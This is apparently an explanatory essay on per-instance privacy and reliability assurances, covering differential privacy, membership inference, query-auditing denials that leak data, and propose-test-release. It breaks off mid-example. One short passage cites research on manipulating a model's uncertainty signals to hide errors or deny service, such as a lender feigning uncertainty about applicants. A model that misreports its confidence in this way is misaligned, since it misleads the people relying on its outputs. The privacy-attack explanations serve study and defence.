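# What certificates, confidence scores and refusals reveal, and how they can be gamed

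## What a per-instance assurance is and what can go wrong with it

A per-instance assurance is a statement of safety, privacy or reliability that someone computes for one input or dataset rather than for all possible ones. Many machine-learning and statistical systems attach such statements to their outputs. An image classifier's label may come with a robustness certificate, a proof that no change to the image smaller than a stated radius r would alter the label. A statistical agency may publish a figure for how much privacy the people in one dataset lost. The issuer is the party that computes the assurance and shows it to others, who base decisions partly on it.

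Campagner, Agnello and colleagues (2025), in *Complete Blood Count and Monocyte Distribution Width–Based Machine Learning Algorithms for Sepsis*, built models that look for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in routine blood counts. They trained the models on patients from one emergency department in Palermo and tested them on five other groups of patients in Italian hospitals; the study covered 5,344 patients in all. Cautious versions of the models can abstain, which means they give no label for a patient (written ⊥ in formulas). Such a model typically abstains when its confidence score, the probability it reports for its own answer, is too low.

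A model abstains when it is uncertain. A system refuses when a rule, a filter or a model classifies answering as not allowed or not safe. From outside, both can look like the same empty answer. But an abstention depends on how clear-cut the patient's values are to the model, while a refusal depends on whatever data the check used, which may include other people's records.

People act on these signals. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women through breast screening at 12 German sites. The software tagged an examination "normal" when it looked highly unsuspicious, raised an alert if a radiologist was about to pass a highly suspicious one, and left the rest unclassified. It tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, and radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on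 those, compared with 30 seconds on the unclassified ones. Some of that gap would exist without the tag, since clear images are quick to read, but seeing "normal" in the worklist also gives a radiologist a reason to move on.

### Why anyone wants the single-case figure

A worst-case guarantee has to hold for every input, so the hardest input limits how strong it can be. If a single image lies on a classifier's decision boundary, no useful radius r holds for all images, even though most of them may be far from the boundary. A per-instance guarantee covers only the input at hand, so it is tighter when that input is easy, and it is often the only useful kind.

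The German screening data show how much an easy case can be worth. Radiologists confirmed cancer in 45 of the 262,055 examinations that the software had tagged normal, about 0.17 per 1,000, against 6.2 per 1,000 among all women screened. (The true figure for the tagged group could be somewhat higher, because some radiologists saw the tag before they read the images.)

The gain in accuracy on high-confidence cases can be uneven, though. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model that read gastrointestinal images under a shift in image resolution was right on 68.3% of all cases and on 85.2% of the quarter it was most confident about. Most of the improvement came from healthy patients. The share of normal cases that the model correctly identified rose from 84.5% to 98.5%, while the share of abnormal cases it identified rose only from 46.1% to 61.1%. A high confidence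 score from this model is good evidence that a "normal" verdict is right, but much weaker evidence that the model catches disease.

Privacy guarantees have the same structure. The usual one bounds what the output could disclose about any person in any dataset. *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy* (Redberg and Wang, 2021) reports that the loss to a particular person in the dataset the issuer actually holds may be orders of magnitude smaller. It builds on *Per-instance Differential Privacy* (2017), which measures the loss for a fixed dataset and a fixed person. *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (2025) uses a related idea and lets the privacy figure vary with the input and the output, on the grounds that some carry less risk than the worst case.

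All of this tightness comes from letting the number depend on the case. That dependence is also the source of the trouble.

### Revealing and distorting

An assurance reveals private data when its value depends on that data and other people see the value. A hospital discloses nothing by computing each patient's privacy loss and keeping the result secret, or by publishing a figure that follows from the algorithm alone. Redberg and Wang point out that the per-instance loss is a function of the entire dataset, so publishing it directly would defeat the purpose of training the model privately. Such a figure can reveal private data even when it is honest and correct. A more exact figure is, if anything, worse, because it reflects the private records more closely.

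Someone distorts an assurance by overstating or understating what is true. The crude way is to give a false number or make a false promise. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that nobody will ever be able to re-identify a person in the database. It published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) to help organisations judge such claims.

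An accurate privacy figure can also mislead. *From One Query to Many* (2026) surveys privacy accounting in retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model looks up documents before it answers. A privacy figure in this setting is meaningful only together with the unit it protects, the scope of the accounting and the boundary of what counts as released. Suppose a service advertises a privacy loss of 0.5, with one document as the protected unit. The generic conversion multiplies that figure by the number of documents a person has in the collection, so the guarantee for someone with 20 documents is a loss of 10, which is close to no guarantee.

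Three parties can cause these failures, including outside users and people who contribute data. An outside user sees assurances and chooses the inputs. They could send the sepsis model a series of nearly identical blood counts and note where the diagnosis turns into ⊥, or search for an input that earns high confidence on a wrong answer. A data contributor knows at least one record and can change it. They may learn something about the other records by comparing the published figure before and after their record is added, and may be able to make a safety check fail for everyone else by planting unusual records.

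The issuer already holds the data, so it contributes to leaks mostly by being careless about what it publishes. It has the most power of the three to distort the number, because it computes the number and often nobody else can check it. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty signals to hide errors or deny service while the model's accuracy stays high. For example, a lender could make its model report uncertainty about applicants it would rather not serve.

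A remedy for one failure may not help with the other. Random noise can hide the records used to compute a privacy figure, but a dishonest issuer can still make the figure up. Letting outsiders check the issuer's work would address this, but in the simplest case it would mean showing them the records.

### Differential privacy

To say how much an assurance reveals, one needs a measure, and the standard one is differential privacy (DP). Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, give the definition, which first appeared in their 2006 conference paper. Call two datasets x and y neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for all neighbours x and y and every set S of possible outputs,

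Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ.

The randomness comes only from M, since the data are fixed. The inequality covers every pair of neighbours, so it also holds with x and y swapped, and the two sets of output probabilities have to be close in both directions. The term δ is a small allowance for failure, which issuers usually set far below one divided by the number of people in the dataset. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called "pure" DP.

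To interpret ε, suppose an observer thinks the dataset is equally likely to be x or y, and then sees M's output. If δ = 0, the observer can then assign either dataset a probability of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 52% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1, 88% for ε = 2 and 99.3% for ε = 5. Deployed systems often use large values of ε, which give weak guarantees. Redberg and Wang cite a 2017 study of Apple's deployment, which found that it permitted a daily privacy loss of up to 6 on one version of Mac OS and 14 on one version of iOS. An issuer with a worst-case figure like that has an obvious motive to quote a per-instance one instead. It may also have a fair argument for doing so, because simulated attacks on trained models have tended to be less successful than large values of ε would allow.

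DP limits only what a person's record adds to what others can learn about them, so others may still learn things about that person. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, an adversary knows that Alice smokes, and a study finds a strong link between smoking and lung disease. The adversary concludes that Alice is at high risk. DP does not prevent this, because the study would have supported the same conclusion without her record.

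The meaning of ε depends on how neighbours are defined. Some definitions let neighbours differ by replacing one record, as here, and others by adding or removing one. A replacement is one removal plus one addition, so a guarantee of ε under the add-or-remove rule becomes 2ε under replacement. If an issuer doesn't state the rule, the reader is uncertain about the guarantee by a factor of two.

**The Laplace mechanism.** The basic way to achieve pure DP for a number f(x) is to add random noise. First find the global sensitivity of f, the most that changing one record can change f in any dataset:

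GS = max |f(x) − f(y)|, over all neighbours x and y.

The mechanism then publishes f(x) + Z, where Z is drawn from the Laplace distribution with scale b = GS/ε, whose density at z is e^(−|z|/b)/(2b). At any output r, the density under x divided by the density under y equals exp(ε(|f(y) − r| − |f(x) − r|)/GS). The difference in the exponent is at most |f(x) − f(y)|, which is at most GS, so the ratio is at most e^ε.

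*Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) works through the example of publishing the average age of 10,000 people aged 0 to 100. One person can change that average by at most 100/10,000 = 0.01 years. With ε = 0.5, the noise has scale 0.02, and the published average is within 0.06 years of the true one with 95% confidence. The worst-case guarantee reduces accuracy so little that a per-instance guarantee would not be worth the effort.

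**Composition.** Privacy losses add up across releases. If one release satisfies DP with ε₁ and a second, with fresh noise, satisfies it with ε₂, the two together satisfy it with ε₁ + ε₂, because the probability ratios multiply and so the exponents add. For t releases that are each (ε, δ)-DP, the total is (tε, tδ), even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Ten answers at ε = 0.5 therefore have a total ε of 5, which raises the ceiling for the observer above from 62% to 99.3%. An answer and an assurance computed from the same records count as two releases, so the assurance needs its own privacy budget.

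Post-processing a private output causes no further privacy loss, as long as it doesn't use the original data again. For example, an issuer may round a noisy count, or suppress it because the noisy value is small. But if the issuer suppresses it because the true count is small, that decision uses the data again, and the guarantee no longer covers it.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tests what a particular attacker can do, whereas DP bounds what any attacker could do. The attacker has one person's record and some published output, and has to decide whether the record was in the data. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a choice between two scenarios. In the IN scenario the record comes from the dataset, and in the OUT scenario it is a fresh draw from the same population. The true-positive rate is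 the probability that the attacker answers "IN" in the IN scenario, and the false-positive rate is the probability of that answer in the OUT scenario.

Gaucher and colleagues argue that membership inference can breach privacy even when the attacker already has the record, because membership alone can be sensitive. For example, a medical study may have a group made up entirely of people with a rare condition, so learning that someone was in that group reveals their diagnosis. Membership inference is also the simplest meaningful privacy attack, so its success can be an early sign of worse leaks.

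Neither rate means much without the other. An attacker who answers "IN" for everybody has a true-positive rate of 100% and has learned nothing. Researchers therefore fix a low false-positive rate, say 0.1%, and report the true-positive rate there. The link to DP follows directly from the definition. Let S be the set of outputs on which the attacker answers "IN". The inequality then becomes

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

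At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and with δ negligible, an attacker can identify at most 0.27% of members if ε = 1 and 14.8% if ε = 5. Auditors use the same inequality to put a lower bound on ε. If an attack reliably identifies 15% of members at that false-positive rate, the system's real ε is above 5, even if its documentation gives a lower value.

### Sensitivity and the five-value median

The average age was easy to protect because no single person can change it much. The median is harder to protect. For example, if values can range from 0 to 100, the dataset {0, 0, 0, 100, 100} has a median of 0. If one person's value changes from 0 to 100, the dataset becomes {0, 0, 100, 100, 100} and the median becomes 100. One person can move the median across the whole range, so its global sensitivity is 100. With ε = 1, the Laplace mechanism adds noise with an average size of 100, which is too much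 for the answer to be useful.

Most datasets are nothing like this one. For {40, 45, 50, 55, 60} the median is 50, and whatever one person does, it stays between 45 and 55. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011), in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, call the relevant quantity the local sensitivity of f at x, the most that changing one record can change the result when one starts from the dataset at hand:

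LS(x) = max |f(x) − f(y)|, over all neighbours y of x.

The global sensitivity is the largest local sensitivity over all datasets. For the median of an odd number of sorted values, LS(x) is the larger of the two gaps between the middle value and its neighbors. Here both gaps are 5. Noise proportional to 5 instead of 100 would give a usable answer, so it is tempting to add exactly that much.

That would not be private. Compare {0, 0, 0, 100, 100} with its neighbour {0, 0, 0, 0, 100}, in which one person's 100 has become a 0:

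- In {0, 0, 0, 100, 100} the gap below the middle value is 0 and the gap above it is 100, so the local sensitivity is 100.
- In {0, 0, 0, 0, 100} both gaps are 0. Replace any one value with anything at all and at least three zeros remain, so the median stays 0 and the local sensitivity is 0.

Both medians are 0. An issuer who scales the noise to the local sensitivity adds noise of scale 100/ε to the first and none to the second. The second dataset therefore always produces 0, while the first produces a non-zero number with probability 1, so anyone who sees a non-zero answer can rule out the second dataset. If S is the set of non-zero outputs, the left side of the DP inequality is 1 and the right side is e^ε · 0 + δ, so δ would have to be 1 whatever the value of ε. Since the medians are equal, the observer learned one person's value only from the amount of noise, which the issuer had chosen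 by looking at the private data.

An assurance can still depend on the data if its value changes slowly from one dataset to the next. Nissim and colleagues replace the local sensitivity with a smooth sensitivity, which takes nearby datasets into account and discounts them by distance:

S(x) = max over all datasets y of LS(y) · e^(−β·d(x, y)),

where d(x, y) is the number of records in which x and y differ and β is a small constant set by ε and δ. For {0, 0, 0, 100, 100} this gives 100. For {0, 0, 0, 0, 100} it gives 100·e^(−β), because a dataset with local sensitivity 100 is one change away. The two noise levels now differ only by the factor e^β, which the privacy guarantee can absorb.

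Smooth sensitivity offers almost no benefit with five values. At ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the rule for Laplace noise makes β about 0.034, and the second dataset has a smooth sensitivity of 97 instead of 100. The benefit is greater for larger datasets. For n values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smooth sensitivity method needs noise of magnitude about 1/(ε²n), while the global method needs 1/ε.

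Bun and Steinke (2019), in *Average-Case Averages*, describe another way to take advantage of a dataset's low local sensitivity, called propose-test-release (PTR). The algorithm proposes a bound on the local sensitivity, checks it with a private test, and answers only if the test passes. If the test fails, the algorithm stops without an estimate, and the people waiting for one can see that it stopped.

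## Testing whether the decision to refuse gives the answer away

A visible stop like PTR's is also an output, and it can reveal private data. Database researchers met this problem in online query auditing. A statistical database holds a sensitive value for each person, such as a salary, and lets users ask for totals or maxima over groups they choose. A program called the auditor checks each query as it arrives. If the answer, combined with earlier ones, would expose someone's value, the auditor returns "denied". Otherwise it returns the exact answer.

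The auditor has to consider queries in combination because answers that are harmless separately can together reveal a private value. *Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases* (Deng, 2010) gives the example of a table of sales commissions where any query that covers fewer than two records is denied. A user asks for the total of domestic commissions in the first quarter, which is 2,500, and then for the same total without Alice, which is 1,700. Both queries are allowed under the rule, and the difference of 800 is Alice's commission.

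### From checking past answers to deciding the next one

An offline auditor checks whether a finished list of queries and their true answers exposed anyone. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives students an exact rule for maximum queries. Each person's value has an upper limit, which is the smallest answer among the queries that include them. A query exposes someone when exactly one of its members has an upper limit equal to its answer. Suppose the maximum of persons 1 and 2 is 9, and the maximum of persons 1 and 3 is 4. Person 1 is at most 4, so the 9 must belong to person 2.

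*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005; journal version *Denials leak information*, 2013) showed that the same rule fails online. Under this rule, the auditor would work out the true answer to the new query, add it to the list, run the offline check and deny the query if the check finds an exposure. Online, the user sees the verdict, which only the data owner sees offline, and the auditor computed it from the answer it is withholding. A user who knows the rule can go through all the datasets that fit the earlier answers and keep only those in which the auditor would have denied the query. If few remain, the denial has revealed about as much as the answer would have.

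### Two denials worked through

Shmatikov presents two examples that he credits to Nissim. In one, the data are three real numbers d₁, d₂ and d₃ with no known limits, and exposure means that the user learns one of them exactly. The user asks for the sum, and the auditor answers 15. The user then asks for the maximum, and the auditor denies the query. Let m be the true maximum:

- m cannot be below 5, because three numbers below 5 do not add up to 15.
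- If m is above 5, the answer exposes nobody. Each value could lie anywhere between 15 − 2m and m. For m = 6, the values could be (6, 6, 3), (4, 5, 6) or (3, 6, 6), among many others, so each person's value could be anything from 3 to 6. The auditor would have answered.
- If m = 5, only (5, 5, 5) fits, and the answer would expose all three people.

The auditor therefore denies the query only when m = 5, and the user learns from the denial that all three values are 5.

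Three equal values are an unlikely coincidence, but the leak doesn't depend on one. Suppose each value lies between 0 and 100, and exposure means learning a value to within 1, which is the same as narrowing it to an interval of width 2 or less. The user asks for d₁ + d₂, and the auditor denies the query. Call the true sum s. If s is at most 100, each of the two values could be anything from 0 to s, so the answer exposes them only if s ≤ 2. If s is above 100, each could be anything from s − 100 to 100, so the answer exposes them only if s ≥ 198. The denial therefore reveals that d₁ and d₂ are both in [0, 2] or both in [98, 100]. (Shmatikov prints [0, 1] and [99, 100], which would be correct if exposure meant an interval of width 1. Under the rule he states, the auditor would also deny a sum of 1.8, and then one of the values could be 1.8.)

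The user next asks for d₂ + d₃, and the auditor answers 50. That rules out the high interval for d₂, so d₁ and d₂ are in [0, 2] and d₃ is in [48, 50]. The user now knows all three values to within 1. The auditor released the 50 because that answer alone narrows d₂ and d₃ only to the range from 0 to 50. The auditor did not account for what its denial had revealed.

If the values are independent and spread evenly over the range, the auditor would deny d₁ + d₂ only once in 2,500 datasets. Maximum queries leak far more often. In another of Deng's examples, the auditor reports that the maximum of t₁, t₂, t₃ and t₄ is 10, and then denies a query for the maximum of t₁, t₂ and t₃. An answer of 10 would have exposed nobody, so the user can infer from the denial that the answer is lower and that t₄ is 10. If the auditor answers 10, the user can ask for the maximum of t₁ and t₂, and a denial then reveals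 that t₃ is 10.

When no two values are equal, one of these two denials occurs in about half of all groups of four. A user who splits the whole database into groups of four therefore learns the exact value of about one person in eight. Kenthapadi (2006) concluded that an attacker could use some previously proposed auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in the data.

### Simulatable decisions

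The remedy of Kenthapadi and colleagues is to make the decision only from what the user already has. Let q₁, …, q_t be the queries up to and including the new one, a₁, …, a_{t−1} the replies to the earlier ones, and X the dataset. In general, the auditor's decision D can depend on all of these. The decision is simulatable if there is a function S such that

D(q₁, …, q_t, a₁, …, a_{t−1}, X) = S(q₁, …, q_t, a₁, …, a_{t−1})

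for every dataset X that fits the earlier replies. S may not use X or the new answer a_t, though it may use the probability distribution that the data came from, if users know it too. A user could run S at home and predict every denial. Since the decision is the same for all the datasets that the user still considers possible, seeing it rules out none of them.

Xiong's *Statistical Databases* gives a general recipe for building such an auditor. The auditor denies a query if the answer would expose someone in at least one dataset consistent with all past replies. For example, after it has reported that three values sum to 15, the dataset (5, 5, 5) is always possible, and a maximum of 5 would then reveal all three values. The auditor therefore denies a query for the maximum, whatever the true values are.

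**Maximum queries.** Kenthapadi and colleagues proved that simulatable auditing is possible for maximum queries under the classical definition of privacy, in which a breach means that someone learns a value exactly. The new answer could be any real number, but the offline rule's result depends only on how that number ranks among the earlier answers. The auditor therefore only has to try each earlier answer, one number in each gap between them, one number below them all and one above.

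The earlier reply gave the maximum of t₁ to t₄ as 10, so the auditor can try 9, 10 and 11 as answers to the next query. If that query is for the maximum of t₁, t₂ and t₃, an answer of 9 would expose t₄, so the auditor always denies it and the attack on groups of four fails. The auditor can reply truthfully to a query for the maximum of t₃, t₄, t₅ and t₆, because none of the three answers would expose anyone.

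Sum queries are easier to audit than maximum queries when the values are unbounded and the concern is exact disclosure, because whether a set of totals exposes somebody depends only on who is in each total. Audit Expert, a 1982 method that Xiong describes, writes each query as a row of zeros and ones and checks whether any combination of rows isolates a single person. This check doesn't use the answers, so the method is already simulatable.

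But exact disclosure is a weak standard, since it doesn't count a user who knows a salary to within a dollar as having learned it. The method also fails when values have limits, as real ones do. Shmatikov points out that if every value is 0 or 1, a total of 2 for two people reveals that both have a 1. For every sum query, some possible dataset would expose values in this way, so an auditor that denies whenever exposure is possible would deny everything. He suggests that the auditor should consider the actual values, but then its refusals could again leak information about them.

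Kenthapadi and colleagues changed the definition of a breach instead. Under their probabilistic version, a breach occurs when the replies substantially change the chance that a person's value lies in some small interval. They showed that simulatable auditing of sum queries is possible under this definition. Without looking at the real dataset, the auditor can randomly draw datasets that fit the earlier replies, use them to estimate the chance of a breach, and deny the query if that chance is too high. However, it will occasionally release an answer that exposes someone.

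The new definition is strict about small groups. If d₁ and d₂ are spread evenly between 0 and 100, learning that they add up to 50 lowers the chance that d₁ is above 90 from 10% to zero. That counts as a breach, even though d₁ could still be anything up to 50. A single total over thousands of people barely changes the odds for any one person's value.

### Why random denials don't help

Xiong also considers a less demanding workaround, in which the auditor keeps the offline rule but also denies some safe queries at random. A denial then no longer proves that the answer was dangerous, but it still makes that more likely. The increase can be calculated for one of Deng's examples.

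A hospital publishes the names and ages of six patients and, in a separate list, their diagnoses: two cases of cancer and one each of flu, gastritis, headache and pneumonia. A user then asks for the same two lists for only two of the patients, Bob and Clark. These lists would reveal each man's diagnosis only if both have the same one, which must be cancer. An auditor that follows the offline rule denies the query only in that case, so its denial reveals that both men have cancer.

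Before the query, the chance that Bob and Clark are the two cancer patients is 1 in 15, or about 7%. Suppose the auditor also denies 10% of safe queries at random. After a denial, the chance is

(1/15) / (1/15 + 14/15 · 0.1) ≈ 42%.

If the auditor denies half of all safe queries, the figure falls to 12.5%, which is still almost double the starting point, and users lose half the answers they could safely have had. They can also ask again. If the auditor makes a fresh random choice each time and denies 10% of safe queries, three denials in a row raise the chance to about 99%. The auditor therefore has to remember which queries it denied at random, and also recognise the same query in different words. (PTR uses randomness differently: it adds noise to the test itself, so that neighbouring datasets have similar chances of passing.)

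### The cost in safe queries

A simulatable auditor denies the query about Bob and Clark every time, although the answer would be harmless in 14 of the 15 possible cases. It also denies every request for a maximum that follows a sum over the same people. Xiong adds that simulatable algorithms can be too slow for practical use. For a mixture of sum and maximum queries, even the offline check has no efficient algorithm unless P = NP.

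Two users can collude by each asking half of a dangerous pair of queries and sharing the answers. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer, 2018), a review for the UK's government statisticians, lists collusion as one of the main problems with refusing queries, along with the computing needed to keep track of past ones. An auditor can pool everyone's queries and treat all users as one attacker, but then one user's questions reduce what the others may ask. A refusal may also reveal something about other users' queries, though never more about the data than those users jointly know.

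Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, developed efficient auditors for maximum queries and for mixtures of maximum and minimum queries. They also found that an auditor of sum queries on a large database needs to deny few of them. But no auditor can answer n independent sum queries on a database of n people, because the answers would determine every value.

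Simulatability is sufficient for a safe denial but not necessary, because a decision could depend on private data and still reveal only something harmless. Lu, Vaidya and colleagues (2014) use this fact in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*. Their auditor solves a set of optimisation problems to work out everything that each denial discloses, and includes it with the past answers when checking the next query. The method covers sums, maxima, minima and deviations. In the interval example, this auditor would record after the first denial that d₁ + d₂ is at most 2 or at least 198, and would then detect that answering 50 to the next query exposes three people.

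In this kind of accounting, the auditor has to look ahead, because if it consults the true values it can reach a point where any reply reveals them. Suppose d₁, d₂ and d₃ are all 5 and the user already knows their sum. If the user then asks for the maximum, answering reveals all three values, and so does a denial under the offline rule. A simulatable auditor avoids this by denying the query whatever the values are.

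### Running the test

The same reasoning applies to any system that sometimes withholds an output, including a filter around a language model, even when nobody sees a refusal. Deng describes a data owner who tries several versions of a medical table and publishes the first safe one. The six patients, from youngest to oldest, are Alice, Bob, Charlie, David, Eve and Fen, and two of them have cancer. The first version groups them by age in pairs, and the owner rejects it because both members of one pair have cancer. The second version groups them in threes, with one cancer case in each group.

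A reader who knows the procedure can infer that the two cancer patients were paired in the rejected version. Charlie and David are the only pair that the second version splits between its groups, so they are the two with cancer.

To test a refusal rule:

1. List every input that can affect the outcome. Besides the query, these may include earlier queries and replies, other users' activity, thresholds, random draws, the true answer, the stored records, any model trained on those records, and any versions that the issuer tried and rejected.
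2. Mark the inputs that the requester lacks, and assume that the requester knows the rule itself. The result can vary from query to query. Suppose a database refuses any query about fewer than five people. If a user asks about the sales department and the staff list is public, the refusal reveals nothing new. If the user asks about employees with HIV, it reveals that there are fewer than five.
3. For each input that the requester lacks, hold everything else fixed and ask whether a different value could change the decision. If so, work out which values lead to a refusal, as with s ≤ 2 and s ≥ 198 above. Those values are what the refusal reveals.
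4. Remove each private input that can change the decision, or decide as if it had the worst value consistent with what the requester knows. If that would refuse too many safe queries, use a randomised test with a proven privacy guarantee.
5. Check the answers separately. The rule that protected Alice's commission passes this test if users already know which records each query covers, because its refusals then reveal nothing. The two answers it allowed still gave her commission away.

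## Answering only when a private test passes

A simulatable auditor decides whether to answer without using the private data, so its refusals are safe but frequent. In *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, Dwork and Lei (2009) base the decision on a test of the data with random noise added, so that no single record can change the chance of a refusal by much. Their method, propose-test-release (PTR), suits statistics whose local sensitivity is usually far below their global sensitivity, such as the median.

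### The procedure

The issuer has a dataset X, a statistic f and the privacy parameters ε and δ. In the standard version, which Redberg, Zhu and Wang (2023), in *Generalized PTR*, set out, the issuer takes five steps:

1. Propose a bound β on the local sensitivity of f at X.
2. Compute the distance D, the smallest number of records that somebody would have to change to turn X into a dataset whose local sensitivity is above β. If X itself violates the bound, D is 0.
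3. Add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to D.
4. If the noisy distance is ln(1/δ)/ε or less, output ⊥ and stop.
5. Otherwise, publish f(X) plus Laplace noise of scale β/ε.

The issuer must not choose β by looking directly at X. Dwork and Lei take β either from general knowledge about the statistic or from an earlier private computation.

Suppose ε = 0.5 and δ is one in a million. The threshold in step 4 is then 13.8/0.5, or about 27.6, and the noise on D has scale 2. Let X be 1,001 values spaced evenly from 0 to 100, so that neighbouring values are 0.1 apart, and let f be the median. The local sensitivity is 0.1. By moving k records away from one side of the median, somebody could open up a gap of 0.1 · (k + 1) next to it. A gap wider than 4 takes 40 changes, so a proposal of β = 4 gives D = 40. Other proposals give other distances:

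| Proposed bound β | Distance D | Chance of an answer | Noise scale β/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 99.9% | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.1% | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 5 in 10 million | 0.1 |

A proposed bound of 2 easily holds for this dataset, but the issuer still almost always outputs ⊥. As Bun and Steinke point out, the bound must also hold for all nearby datasets. In this example, it has to be about 40 times the actual local sensitivity before an answer is nearly certain. With more data, a smaller bound is enough. With 10,001 values over the same range, the gaps shrink to 0.01, so β = 0.4 gives the same D of 40 and the noise scale falls to 0.8.

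### Why the output is private

The proof starts from the fact that D has global sensitivity 1, meaning that it changes by at most 1 between neighbours. Suppose X and Y differ in one record, and the nearest dataset that violates the bound is 20 changes away from Y. Then X is at most 21 changes away from that dataset, because one change turns X into Y. The same argument holds with X and Y swapped. Laplace noise of scale 1/ε therefore makes the noisy distance ε-DP. The choice between ⊥ and an answer uses only the noisy distance, so it is post-processing, and the probabilities of ⊥ on neighbouring datasets differ by at most a factor of e^ε.

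What the answer itself adds depends on whether the bound holds for X:

- If it does, changing one record of X changes f by at most β, and noise of scale β/ε protects the answer with a loss of ε. The test and the answer together have a loss of 2ε.
- If it doesn't, the noise on the answer may be far too small. But D is then 0, so the issuer answers only if the Laplace noise in step 3 exceeds ln(1/δ)/ε by itself. The probability of that is ½ · e^(−ln(1/δ)), which is δ/2.

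PTR is therefore (2ε, δ)-DP, and the example above has a total ε of 1 rather than 0.5. The δ covers the chance that the test passes when it should fail, which can be a serious privacy failure. The dataset {0, 0, 0, 100, 100} has a median of 0, while its neighbour {0, 0, 100, 100, 100} has a median of 100. If the issuer proposes β = 1 and the test wrongly passes, the noise on the answer has a scale of only 2, and a published value near 0 all but rules out the neighbour. Laplace noise has no upper limit, so a wrong pass is always possible. Bun and Steinke note that PTR can't achieve pure DP for this reason.

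Without the noise in step 3, the refusal would leak information about individual records. Suppose the issuer proposes β = 1 and answers whenever the bound holds. The dataset {0, 0, 0, 100, 100} has a local sensitivity of 100 and always produces ⊥, while {0, 0, 0, 0, 100} has a local sensitivity of 0 and always produces an answer. Someone who knows that four of the records are 0, 0, 0 and 100 can tell from a ⊥ that the fifth is 100.

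Requiring a larger distance wouldn't help. If the issuer answered exactly when D is 28 or more, some neighbouring datasets would still have D = 28 and D = 27, and anyone who saw ⊥ could tell with certainty which of the two the issuer held. With the noise, the issuer answers 58% of the time at D = 28 and 36% of the time at D = 27. The ratio is 1.60, just within the limit of e^0.5 ≈ 1.65.

### The interquartile-range algorithm

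Dwork and Lei built their first PTR algorithm for the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The IQR measures how spread out the data are, and a few extreme values barely affect it.

A fixed bound like β = 4 makes little sense here because the spread is unknown and could be a thousandth or a million, so the algorithm works with ratios. Let H be the logarithm of the IQR to the base 1 + 1/ln n, where n is the number of records. For n = 10,000, adding one to H increases the IQR by about 10.9%. The proposal is that one record changes H by at most one.

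To test this, the issuer divides the line into bins that run from each whole number to the next, finds the bin that contains H, and counts how many records somebody would have to change to push H out of it. Call this count A. If A is at least 2, every neighbouring dataset has its H in the same bin, so the proposal holds. The issuer adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to A and outputs ⊥ if the result is (ln n)² + 1 or less. Otherwise the issuer publishes

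IQR · (1 + 1/ln n)^Z,

where Z is Laplace noise of scale 1/ε.

With a single set of bins, the issuer would often output ⊥ even when the IQR is stable. For example, the 10,000 values 0.01, 0.02, …, 100 have an IQR of 50, which gives H = 37.95, very close to the bin edge at 38. Changing about 25 records is enough to push H over the edge. That is below the threshold of about 86, so the issuer would almost certainly output ⊥.

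The algorithm therefore has a second set of bins, shifted by half a unit. H is near the middle of the bin from 37.5 to 38.5, and somebody would have to change about 230 records to push it out. Every number is at least a quarter of a unit from the nearest edge in at least one of the two sets. The issuer tries the whole-number bins first and uses the shifted ones if that gives ⊥.

Here the test with the shifted bins passes, and the issuer publishes a rough private estimate of the IQR. With ε = 0.5, the estimate falls between about 43 and 58 half of the time. Dwork and Lei use the private IQR mainly to set the scale for other algorithms. For instance, their median algorithm uses bins whose width is the private IQR divided by the cube root of n.

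The IQR algorithm is (3ε, n^(−ε ln n))-DP. Each of the two tests adds ε to the privacy loss, and the one published answer adds another ε. A test passes wrongly only if A is at most 1 and the noise is above (ln n)². The noise is that large with probability ½ · e^(−ε(ln n)²), or ½ · n^(−ε ln n). Two tests double this to n^(−ε ln n), which is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ for n = 10,000 and ε = 0.5.

On well-behaved data, ⊥ becomes rare as the dataset grows. Dwork and Lei assume the records are a random sample from a distribution with some density at both quartiles, so that many values lie near each one. The number of records somebody would have to change then grows at least as fast as n^(2/3), while the threshold grows only as (ln n)². Between n = 10,000 and n = 1,000,000, n^(2/3) rises from 464 to 10,000 and the threshold from 86 to 192. Under this assumption, the chance of ⊥ shrinks at least as fast as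 n^(−ε ln n).

The privacy guarantee holds even when the assumption fails. For example, if the data form two clusters with one of the quartiles in the empty space between them, the issuer will probably output ⊥, but privacy is still protected. Dwork and Lei add that high sensitivity may indicate that the statistic isn't informative for that dataset, in which case there is little point in insisting on an answer.

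### What the bins are for

Avella-Medina and Brunel (2020), in *Propose, Test, Release*, argue that the bins in the original median algorithm cause needless refusals and larger errors, and try to avoid using bins. Their issuer counts how many records would have to change to move the result by more than a chosen amount η, adds noise to the count, and answers only if the noisy count is above 1 + ln(2/δ)/ε. They state that their Laplace version is (2ε, δ)-DP.

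An example shows that it isn't. Let η = 4, and take 500 records at 49.8, one at 50 and 500 at 53.9. The median is 50. Moving it by more than 4 means pushing it below 46 or above 54, which takes 501 changes. Now change one record from 49.8 to 53.9. The median becomes 53.9, and pushing it below 49.9 is enough to move it by more than 4. That takes only two changes, because 499 records are still at 49.8.

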